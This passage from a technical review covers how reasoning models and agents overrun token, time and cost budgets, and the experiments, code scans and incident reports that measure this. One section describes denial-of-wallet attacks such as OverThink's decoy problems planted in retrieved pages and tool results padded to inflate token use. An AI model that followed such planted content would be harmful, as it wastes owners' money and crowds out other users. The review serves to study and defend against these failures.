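Frontier models face the same risk because their reasoning and visible answer still share one output limit. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026) lists that limit as 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026. At 64 tokens per second, a model would take 33 minutes to write that much. Agents can also run out of turns. In the same study, 321 agent runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 95 with DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a limit of 100 model responses.

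Some models fail to reply much more often than others. In October 2026, Yang and Wang gave 12 recent models 76 engineering problems each about loaded steel beams and spinning disks (*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, 2026). Half of the problems were physically impossible. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, replied every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to reply to 6 problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 to 12 and Gemini 4 Argon to 19.

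Fifteen of Gemini 4 Argon's missing replies were to the 20 impossible beam problems. Ten of these calls reached the 45-minute time limit, and the other five ended after repeated errors in the software that ran the test. An endless search for a solution that doesn't exist can't be the whole explanation, because the model correctly rejected all 18 impossible disks. The calculation wasn't too difficult either. When Yang and Wang asked only for the load at which a beam would collapse, the model was accurate in all ten of the beam and disk calculations they tried.

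Models use up their budget less often on easier tasks. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about law, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting used up its budget on 20 of 600 questions (3.3%).

None of these figures shows whether a frontier model was looping. Some providers hide the model's reasoning, so a tester who gets no answer often can't tell whether the model was repeating a sentence or working through a long, sensible calculation. The time limit may also have cut off some runs that were close to finishing.

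### Inputs designed to cause overwork

An attacker can try to cause long runs. An early method, from 2020, was the "sponge example", an input that makes a neural network use much more energy and time than an ordinary input does. The first attacks on language models aimed to lengthen a single reply. One, Engorgio, used prompts that kept the model from ending its output.

Another attack, OverThink (2025), targets reasoning models. According to the summary in *Clawdrain* (2026), it places decoy problems in material that the model retrieves, such as a web page. The model then spends tokens on the decoys as well as on the user's question. This extra work happens in the hidden reasoning, so the visible answer need not get longer.

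Attacks on agents can increase token use even more because each tool result can lead to another call. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker controls the text a tool returns. In the most extreme case, on a standard test of tool use, Mistral-Large used 57,255 tokens, 658 times its normal amount. The agents still completed most of their tasks correctly, so checking the final answer would not have revealed the attack. OverThink's method, adapted to run over several tool calls, also raised token use in some models, but less reliably.

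The ratio is so large partly because the normal run used only about 87 tokens. The 50-step agent described earlier sends over a million tokens of input in ordinary use. The increase is still serious for a service that handles many small requests. If one request in a hundred used 658 times as many tokens, the total would rise more than sevenfold.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, a study of defences, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report that the same attack raised energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. The attack also filled 35% to 74% of the graphics memory set aside for conversations in progress, which would leave less room for other users. They count an attack as successful even if the agent finishes its task, because the owner still pays for the extra work.

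An attacker can increase the number of tokens an agent processes without making it take more steps. Chen and colleagues describe attacks that add useless text to a tool's result, which then stays in the agent's history. If a result at step 5 contains 10,000 extra tokens and the agent resends its full history at every step until step 50, the total input grows by 450,000 tokens. False error messages can have a similar effect by prompting the agent to try again.

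### OWASP's category for excessive use

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls this problem "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines it as a weakness in an application that "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one use of the model. The results can include an unavailable service and "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the owner's bill. The category also covers copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries.

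Unbounded consumption ranked last of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list. It ranks sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, behind prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks and poisoned data or models. OWASP (2026) says the new edition, published in August, draws on thousands of real security incidents. However, the list ranks risks to applications and does not show how often such attacks happen or how much they cost.

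## Experiments that give models and agents a deadline or a budget

An owner who wants to avoid wasted runs could first ask the agent how much a task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models answer that question: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The four kinds of task were pushing boxes around a small grid in the puzzle game Sokoban, answering questions that take several searches, fixing reported faults in software, and managing a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and space.

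Estimating uses tokens, so an agent that kept pausing to estimate would change the total it was trying to predict. Lin, Wang and colleagues therefore recorded each run without asking for estimates. They then replayed the record up to each turn and told the same model how much it had used so far. The model had to give a range for how much more it would use, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish.

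In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. A model's performance on a task was a poor predictor of how accurate its estimates were. Opus answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but its ranges contained the amount it actually still needed only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet.

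Even late warnings can save tokens. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% (Opus) to 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For example, if 100 runs use the same number of tokens each and half of them fail, each success takes 2 runs' worth of tokens. If early stopping saves half the tokens in the failed runs and loses three successes, that falls to about 1.6. These figures don't count the tokens used to ask the question at every turn. The savings were close to zero on the search questions, where most runs ended before any warning.

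Training improved a small Qwen model's predictions of whether it would finish a Sokoban puzzle much more than its estimates of the resources it would use. Learning from examples raised the accuracy of its yes-or-no predictions from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training by trial and error, the ranges it gave for resource use still missed the actual amount more than half the time.

### When the late answers are the good ones

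A model with a firm deadline can lose its best answers. The simulated laboratory of Barazandeh and colleagues rejects a sample whenever no valid answer arrives in time. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting one earns nothing, minus a tiny penalty for removing it. The simulation specifies every probability, so the best decision is always known and the loss caused by the deadline can be measured exactly.

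When time didn't matter, reasoning reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's average loss compared with the best choice from 0.268 in fast mode to 0.057 in thinking mode, across 1,200 decisions. Most of the loss in fast mode came from requests for more measurements or adjustments when there was no time left for them.

A laboratory can overestimate the value of reasoning under a deadline if it multiplies the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of all answers, because the on-time answers may be worth less than the late ones. Suppose all answers are valid, they improve on rejection by 0.2 on average, and half arrive in time. The predicted value is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the on-time answers improve on rejection by only 0.05 and the late ones by 0.35, the actual value is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction.

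To see where the error comes from, let *T* be 1 for an answer that arrives in time and 0 for a late one, and let *v* be the answer's gain over rejection. The laboratory receives the average of *Tv*, which is

E[*Tv*] = E[*T*] × E[*v*] + Cov(*T*, *v*).

The covariance, Cov(*T*, *v*), measures how far timeliness and value rise and fall together. If late answers are better, it is negative, and the simple prediction is too high by

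*s*(1 − *s*) × (*v*_late − *v*_on),

where *s* is the share of answers that arrive in time, and *v*_late and *v*_on are the average gains of late and on-time answers. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. The error disappears if every answer is on time or every answer is late.

Barazandeh and colleagues then collected answers to 1,200 new decisions, allowing 60 seconds for each. About 45% of the thinking-mode answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline. These on-time answers gained 0.051 on average, while the late ones gained 0.251. The simple prediction was a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the laboratory would have received 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions reduced the prediction to 0.047, still about twice the true value.

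The reason is that thinking mode lets the model choose how much to reason. Of the answers that beat the deadline, 96% used no reasoning tokens. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time. Harder decisions may have led to both longer reasoning and larger gains, so these figures don't show how much the reasoning itself contributed. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed that the simple prediction overstated thinking's advantage, but did not confirm that fast mode was better overall at 2.1 seconds.

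The results for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 were inconclusive. Its average loss was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference small enough to be chance. The test also detected no change in the advantage of thinking between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines. Sonnet's fast mode was already about as good as Haiku's thinking mode, which may have left little room for improvement. However, the tests could not rule out effects of a few hundredths.

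Other strong models did slow down on difficult cases. Claude Opus 5.5 typically took 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 on hard ones. It gained 0.454 per decision when it had enough time, but only 0.047 with a 2.1-second deadline, compared with 0.284 for Sonnet's fast mode, so the best model depended on the deadline.

Whether an answer meets the deadline also depends on when the clock starts. The 2.1-second limit ran from when the test software sent the request. In another test, it ran from when the measurement became available. Preparing and spacing out the requests typically took 4.6 seconds, so at least 96.5% of answers missed the deadline in both modes, however quickly the model replied.

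### Sharing a graphics processor

Other users' requests can make the same model miss a deadline. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the load on one processor from 8 requests to 56, as described earlier, nearly all the thinking answers missed the 45-second deadline. The average answer took 48 seconds longer. About 8 of those seconds came from a longer wait for the first token, and the other 40 came from slower writing, as the speed of each answer fell from about 36 tokens per second to 17.

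At these speeds, the deadline left room for about 600 tokens instead of 1,500. A typical thinking answer under heavy load needed about 1,260. Fast answers used only seven tokens and all arrived in time under both loads, so a busy service could switch to short answers and still make decisions.

A service can also request answers both with and without thinking, and use the one with thinking only if it arrives in time. Barazandeh and colleagues estimated that this would beat the better single mode by an average of only 0.008 per decision across five deadlines, at 1.78 times the price of thinking alone.

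### Negotiating against the clock

A model can also fail to act on a deadline it knows about. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer in 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation counted time for each message as if someone were speaking it at 150 words per minute. One group of agents learned the total time at the start, and another also saw the time remaining at every turn.

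With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, agents that knew only the total time reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%), compared with 97 of 300 (32%) for agents that saw the remaining time. Opening offers were about equally good in both groups, but agents with the countdown had six times the odds of accepting an offer.

The agents had enough time to agree. Their messages averaged about 90 words, or 37 seconds of speech, so even the shortest time limit allowed about six messages. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five messages, 99% of the negotiations ended in a deal.

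Reminding the agents at each turn to act urgently, without giving any numbers, produced more deals than the countdown. Telling them to work out the remaining time themselves raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 2% to 36% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and from 43% to 56% for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5-mini's share fell from 16% to 14%. Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31% of negotiations with reasoning off and none with it on, because it generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens before each message.

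The countdown helped significantly in only five of the ten model settings tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal in any condition, so its results are weak evidence about its sense of time. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have negotiated better.

### Working for a set time

More recent agents differ widely in how well they control their running time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different period each time, and the longest period was typically 16 times the shortest. Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code and the two OpenAI models ran in Codex, the companies' own programs for running agents. The agents could check the time, and nothing forced them to stop when the requested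 period ended.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which runs missed it | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical factor by which forecasts missed | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

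Fable ran too long on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, usually after about a third of the requested time. It mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. On one hard question with a 75-second request, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, counted its 75 seconds from then and answered after 15 minutes. Switching the programs that ran Fable and Astra changed little, so most of the difference between the two came from the models.

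Stopping early can make sense if the work is finished. For about two thirds of tasks, the longest run scored the same as the shortest. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% with a 15-minute request and 100% with a one-hour request.

An agent can also meet its deadline without making full use of its time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them the agent went to sleep after apparently finishing, and in 74 it spent the end of the run checking earlier work. Sleeping uses few tokens, but it keeps a rented machine occupied.

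The forecasts came from a separate test, in which the agents predicted how long they would take without being given a target time. They mostly guessed too high, the opposite of the bias in *BAGEN*. The two tests used different models and different kinds of estimate. In this one, agents predicted the minutes needed before they started, while in *BAGEN* they predicted the remaining cost. An owner therefore can't correct every estimate the same way, such as by doubling it.

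Estimating how long a finished run had taken was easier, as long as the record contained clues. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and similar evidence from finished runs, the error in Sol's estimates of its own working time rose from about 7% to a factor of 5.4. This suggests that agents infer elapsed time from external evidence and can't reliably track it without that evidence.

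### Asking for a certain number of tokens

The simplest way to try to make a model stop is to state a token budget in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model R1 thought for about 8,000 tokens on contest problems whatever budget the prompt stated. Raising the budget from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens made its responses only 5% longer. Like Fable, R1 overshot short budgets and undershot long ones. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that, on programming tasks, a stated budget could influence the length of the reasoning but not reliably limit it.

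A likely reason is that training often rewards a correct answer regardless of its length. The model learns how much reasoning a problem usually needs, and stating a budget in the prompt does little to change that. Its usual method then needs more tokens than a tight budget allows and fewer than a generous one provides. For example, *TimeStampEval* (2025) found that Gemini Flash 2.5 typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether its settings allowed 1,000 or 20,000.

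Enforcing a token budget with a cutoff can produce the empty answers described earlier. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) limited Qwen3-8B's whole output to 256 tokens. Reasoning used all of them, and accuracy on school mathematics problems was 8.4%. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured 18.0% for the same model and limit with reasoning on, and 87.0% with it off. With twice the budget, the reasoning version reached only 67.6%. A model under a plain cutoff therefore behaves like a contract algorithm interrupted too early, and it may not even have planned for the limit.

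Models that normally reason briefly perform better under token limits. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared six models under limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Their performance under these limits depended more on how few tokens they normally used than on their accuracy without a limit. Their normal use ranged from an average of about 4,800 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,100 for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

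### Forcing an answer

With an open model, the operator can interrupt the reasoning, insert the marker that normally ends it and let the model write its answer. This saves whatever progress the model has made. Repeating the interruption at different points gives a performance profile. This profile from *ThinkBit* (2026) shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems for a small Qwen model and a heavily compressed copy of it.

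| Reasoning tokens allowed | Original model | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 41.4% |
| 2,000 | 77.0% | 41.8% |
| 4,000 | 82.4% | 43.2% |
| 8,000 | 86.0% | 40.4% |
| 16,000 | 90.0% | 41.4% |
| 32,000, no forced answer | 90.2% | 27.8% |

Stopping the original model early causes moderate losses, and its last 16,000 tokens add almost nothing. The compressed copy gains nothing from reasoning beyond 4,000 tokens, and without a forced answer it often never finishes. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* found a similar benefit from forcing several models that write programs to stop reasoning. Qwen3-8B did better with a well-chosen forced ending than when it stopped on its own. The best stopping point varied between models.

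Of these methods, forced endings bring a model closest to an anytime algorithm. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted open models 10% to 90% of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. With a few exceptions, the models gave better answers when interrupted later.

But an anytime algorithm already has an answer stored when it is interrupted, whereas the model still has to write one. When models were interrupted early on hard problems, their answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual because they continued reasoning in the answer. In programming tasks, they did this in the code comments. Demanding the final answer immediately usually shortened the mathematics answers but made them less accurate. A system with a strict deadline must therefore interrupt the model early enough to leave time for the answer,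 and must also limit the answer's length.

When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models dropped their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the request came near the end, some models wrote more than they would have without it.

Answer quality may also improve suddenly. In the auction tasks of *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), four small models had to compare several options before bidding. With seven options, half of their runs finished the list only after 544 to 840 tokens. After finishing it, the models chose correctly 84% to 89% of the time, but stopping just before finishing lost much of the benefit. When the models had up to 4,096 tokens and could decide when to stop, they usually stopped after 980 to 1,390 tokens and recovered almost all the value that the tighter limits had lost.

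Forced endings also require access to the model while it is reasoning. Wu and colleagues could not run their test on commercial models, because the providers' interfaces do not let users interrupt the reasoning and continue from there.

### Effort settings

Providers of commercial models usually offer an effort setting instead, such as low, medium or high. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of the open model Kimi K3 created its levels. They trained a separate version of the model for each level, with a penalty for exceeding that level's budget, and then trained one model to imitate them all.

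An effort setting changes how much a model tends to reason, but it does not set a deadline or guarantee an answer if someone interrupts the model. In Barazandeh and colleagues' first test, Haiku's slowest 1% of answers took at least 8.6 seconds at low effort and 14.2 seconds at high effort. The higher setting cost about a third more and did not detectably improve the decisions. On tasks like these, a laboratory would do better to start at low effort and raise it only if the answers improve.

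### Training with a visible budget

Training can make a model respond to a stated budget. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a timer it could check while reasoning. The model was first trained on a million worked examples that met their time limits, and was then trained by trial and error. In this second stage, late answers earned nothing, while correct answers on time earned a reward plus a bonus proportional to sin(π*t*/2*T*), where *t* is the time used and *T* the time allowed.

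The bonus rises with the time used, so a correct answer given after half the allowed time receives 71% of the full bonus. This teaches the model to use all of its time, which suits a user who wants the most thorough answer by a fixed time. The bonus is the opposite of the penalty for delay in the theory of when to stop computing, and a user who pays for each second would not want it.

Ma and colleagues tested the model with three quarters of the time it normally needed for each problem. After all the training, the share of answers on time rose from 30% to 53% on contest mathematics, from 36% to 52% on advanced science questions and from 48% to 56% on easier mathematics, so almost half were still late. Accuracy rose by 7, 16 and 10 percentage points respectively. Most of the improvement in on-time answers came from the worked examples, which alone raised the shares to 47%, 48% and 56%.

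The same study found that the best model size depends on how slow the model's tools are. In a text adventure with no added delay, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions because it could take more turns in the same time. When each action took about 50 seconds, all the models took a similar number of turns, and the largest did best in all four games tested.

Lamb and colleagues extended this kind of training to budgets for a whole agent run. Their agents saw the total and remaining budget at every turn, measured in steps, tool calls or tokens. Seeing the budget was not enough for models without this training. On a test of everyday app tasks with a 36-step budget, one such model with 9 billion parameters succeeded within budget only 37% of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 19% of the time.

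They compared eleven training rewards. One of the simplest, which gives zero to any run that exceeds its budget, came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method on average. Replacing the zero with a penalty of −1 generally made the agents keep to their budgets most reliably, but raised the average gap to 6.0 points. Under that reward, failing within the budget scores higher than succeeding just over it, so the agent has a reason to give up early. Cutting off training runs at the budget led to a gap of 7.6 points, possibly because the agents never learned from what happened after the limit.

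With only ten steps, the better-trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step, while agents that Lamb and colleagues trained only to succeed made about one. The improvement carried over to budgets not used in training and to a different set of assistant tasks. No method kept every run within its budget, so an owner still needs a cap enforced from outside the agent.

An agent trained this way resembles a contract algorithm that can see its remaining time and adjust. It can pace itself toward a known limit, but it may have nothing ready if the limit is moved earlier. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses that case by choosing the cutoff at random during training. The model has to answer from whatever reasoning it has completed, and the reward depends on its answers at many cutoffs. Models trained with random cutoffs did better than conventionally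 trained ones, both when interrupted and when they had time to finish.

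## Surveys of agent code and reports of runaway bills

Hou and colleagues built a tool called IAL-Scan to find agent programs that lack an outside limit. It searches source code, without running it, for "infinite agentic loops", which are paths that can keep calling a model or a tool with no guarantee of stopping.

They scanned 6,549 Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, leaving out tutorials and isolated examples. The tool reported 74 possible defects. Two of the researchers read the code behind each one, and the team confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

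### An exit that depends on the model

The web-search loop in bisheng, mentioned earlier, is the main example. The code works like this:

1. It sends the message history to the model.
2. The model returns a reply with a finish reason, a label for why it stopped writing. The label "tool_calls" means that it is waiting for a tool.
3. If the model asked for a web search, the code adds the reply and a tool message to the history.
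4. If the finish reason was "tool_calls", the code goes back to step 1. Otherwise it returns the reply.

The code can repeat in a second way. If the model's reply contains only calls to some other tool, a "break" command exits the tool-handling code but not the outer loop. The finish reason is still "tool_calls" and the history has not changed, so the code sends the model the same messages again. The tool never runs, and the loop ends only if the model replies differently.

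The loop can end when the model stops asking for tools, but a bound has to end it after a known number of rounds or a known time, whatever the model writes. Suppose the model asks for another search after 90% of its replies. The average request then needs ten model calls, which might look fine in testing, but about 27 requests in a million need more than 100. In practice, the chance of another search may also change as the history fills up, or because an attacker has written a web page that keeps the model searching.

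### Limits that miss the loop

Most popular frameworks, the ready-made toolkits for building agents, let developers limit the number of turns or iterations. Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave this limit out, switch it off or attach it to a part of the program other than the one that repeats.

Suppose an agent that writes reports may take at most ten turns per attempt, and a second model checks each report and sends bad ones back. The turn count resets with each new attempt, so thirty rejections could lead to 31 attempts and 310 turns, and nothing limits the number of rejections. A limit bounds a loop only if every pass through the loop counts toward it and nothing inside the loop resets the count.

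Retries after an error were the most common pattern among the 68 defects:

| What repeats without an effective limit | Defects |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between several agents | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that set the agent off again | 7 |
| Agents that run, instruct or evaluate other agents | 5 |

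One project, LiteRAG, keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one that it can read and that passes a later check. It ignores the errors from unreadable plans, so a model that always made the same formatting mistake would keep the loop running indefinitely.

A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar defect. If the model's reply is empty, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. If the reply was empty because reasoning had used up the token limit, each retry could fail for the same reason, and the prompt would grow slightly each time.

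### How the scanner decides

A search for loop commands would miss many of these defects. In the framework LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a loop without a loop command by linking step A to step B and step B back to step A. IAL-Scan therefore translates code from eight frameworks into one common description. It then draws a graph of which operations can lead to which others, and looks for groups that can lead back to themselves. It discards groups that make no costly calls and add nothing to a stored history. For the rest, it checks whether a limit covers the whole loop.

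This stage produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then read the relevant code and filtered out the candidates that looked harmless, leaving 74 for people to review. Of these, 68 (91.9%) were real defects. In the six false alarms, the program had a working limit that was hard to see, such as the framework's default of three iterations.

The number of defects the scanner missed is much less certain. Hou and colleagues also gave the 264 projects to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and to GPT-5.5 on its own. Codex found 50 of the 68 defects and GPT-5.5 found 23, and their other alerts led the reviewers to seven defects that IAL-Scan had missed. Codex reached its three-minute timeout or an error limit in 75 projects. Hou and colleagues did not make the same comparison on the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates. The filter was also somewhat unreliable, since two repeat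 runs on the same candidates kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 defects.

The 47 affected projects are about 0.7% of the total, which is best treated as a minimum for this type of defect. The reviewers confirmed the defects by reading code, so the figure measures how many projects lacked limits, not how many ever ran out of control.

The scanner also can't detect when an agent repeats essentially the same action in different forms. An agent limited to 50 turns could waste its whole run rewording the same failed search, and the scanner would report no defect because the loop has a limit. Nor can it detect repetition within a single reply, like the loops in the contest answers, because that repetition doesn't appear in the program's code.

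### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, looked for real cases of overspending in the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, where users report faults, by searching for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan kept a report if it stated a loss or a multiplied token count, described how the failure happened, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement.

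Of 167 candidates, 110 met these conditions. Khan counts 63 of them as confirmed overruns in real use. In another 28, maintainers acknowledge that a spending control is missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. The reports date from 2023 to April 2026.

Khan sorted all 110 into eight groups by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
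| Missing or wrong information about spending | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growth through stored data | 13 |
| No budget setting in the framework | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Only about a quarter of the reports are mainly about retry loops. In one of the others, a component that keeps notes on an agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call, so a limit on the number of calls would not have helped.

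An agent that delegates work can overspend even when the program checks its budget. Suppose an agent has $1 left and starts three helpers at the same moment. Each helper checks the balance, finds $1 and spends 80 cents, so together they spend $2.40. The balance was correct at each check, but no helper accounted for what the others were about to spend. Khan also built and tested a budget library to prevent this kind of mistake.

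Most of the recorded losses are modest. The largest, about $2,150, was reported by a user of the open-source assistant Danswer and makes up most of the catalogue's total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported spending $235 in four days. The agent was stuck in a loop of compaction, which shortens a long history to save tokens, so a feature meant to reduce the cost was increasing it. A fix came within two days.

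Quick fixes were common, but Khan found none that came before a user had paid. This is not very damning, because a collection of reported overruns could hardly include one that somebody had prevented.

### How far the catalogue can be trusted

Khan and a second rater independently labelled each report as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment. They agreed on 89.4% of 113 ratings. Some labels are much more common than others, so two people who assigned them at random in the same proportions would still agree about 35% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

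(0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.84.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.84 is high. Kappa was only 0.44 for the eight causes, which is understandable because a single incident can involve a retry loop, a growing history and a missing budget setting at once. So the counts in the table are rough, and Khan calls the grouping exploratory.

The high score does not directly support the number 63 either, because the raters did not score the division into confirmed overruns, acknowledged gaps and requests. Khan made that division separately. The raters disagreed most about whether something was an unfixed bug or a feature request. For example, "Can we control X?" could be either.

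Khan warns against using the catalogue to estimate how often overruns occur. Projects qualified partly because they had a budget option or because someone had already complained about overspending, so the search was bound to find overruns. Reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects and users also grew.

As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects, chosen without searching for keywords about spending, and found similar reports in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that the problem is confined to a few badly built projects. But only one person classified the reports, and a project counted if it had a single report, so the 60% is the share of projects with at least one report rather than the chance that an agent will overspend.

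### The accounting agent

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes the most expensive well-documented malfunction. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covers the incident for a security news site, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells the sequence of events.

A global financial-services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a field that should have been empty. The tool it called to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. By the time someone caught it, it had run up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

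After the tool failed, the agent ran up the bill because it had no limit on its attempts and no fallback action, such as setting the record aside for a person. At the average price of about $3.33 per call, a limit of 200 calls would have capped the bill at roughly $670.

The agent made over four calls per second. If it had made them one at a time, each reply would have had to arrive in less than a quarter of a second, which is too fast for most language models. The calls probably ran in parallel, or many of them went to other paid services. In either case, a person reading a daily spending report would have learned of the problem far too late.

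### The network-scanning agent

A smaller bill from May 2026 had a different cause. Someone asked an agent to scan DN42, a private network where hobbyists practise running internet equipment. Lan Tian (2026) wrote about the agent that month in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes the bill and attributes the explanation to the operator.

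The agent proposed a scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of a breakdown. It rented five machines from Amazon's cloud service, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gibibytes of memory. Cross estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. When the agent hit errors setting up the machines, it resubmitted the same template, and each attempt created another set of machines and load balancers, which spread traffic between the machines. After about a day the operator noticed the charges and shut the agent down. The bill was $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894.

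The first mistake was provisioning too much capacity, but according to the operator, the repeated deployments caused most of the bill. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since five machines alone would have reached that total in a day only if each had cost about $54 an hour, many times the normal price for their size.

These retries cost more than those of a job that keeps timing out, because each attempt left something running. Suppose one set of equipment costs $10 an hour and the agent adds another set every hour. After 24 hours the bill is $3,000, compared with $240 for a single set.

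Even with more equipment, the agent could not have completed the most ambitious version of the task. Lan Tian discusses how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2¹²⁰ internet addresses. At 30 million addresses per second, roughly the most that 20 gigabits per second allows, a full scan would take more than 10²¹ years, so the agent could only have covered selected parts of the block.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for the accounting agent. Cross identifies Lan Tian as the operator, but Lan Tian's own post refers to the operator as someone else. Members of the network also tried to confuse the agent and exhaust its context, so its behaviour after they found it was not purely a malfunction.

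### What public reports leave out

None of these sources counts the agents that ran normally, so they can't show how likely a runaway bill is. They also miss most of the places where one might happen. Khan covered only English-language, open-source projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, and companies usually keep records of their own incidents private. The financial-services company in the accounting case is unnamed.

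Public accounts often omit the technical details needed to establish a cause. Churchill does not say which model the accounting agent used, how many calls ran at once, which services charged for them or how anyone noticed. Without a log of the calls, readers cannot tell whether the agent repeated one failed correction 15,000 times or tried thousands of different ones. A check for identical actions would have caught only the repeated correction.

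The size of a bill does not reliably show what went wrong. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project using Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. The spending averaged about $12,000 a day, a much slower rate than the accounting agent's $50,000 in an hour. A weekly spending review could have caught Amazon's overspending early, whatever its cause.

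Stolen account access can also cause a runaway bill, even when every agent is working correctly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who use or sell stolen access to other people's AI accounts, leaving victims with hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud charges. An owner who sees only the total would need to check who made the calls before looking for a loop in an agent.

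The amount reported may also differ from the amount lost, as when Amazon cut the scanning agent's bill by 71%. If a limit stops an agent after $20, neither the owner nor a journalist has much reason to write about it. Public cases therefore come mostly from systems where limits were missing or failed, so they are poor evidence of how often limits work.

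## Official accounts of stalled vehicles and overloaded data centres

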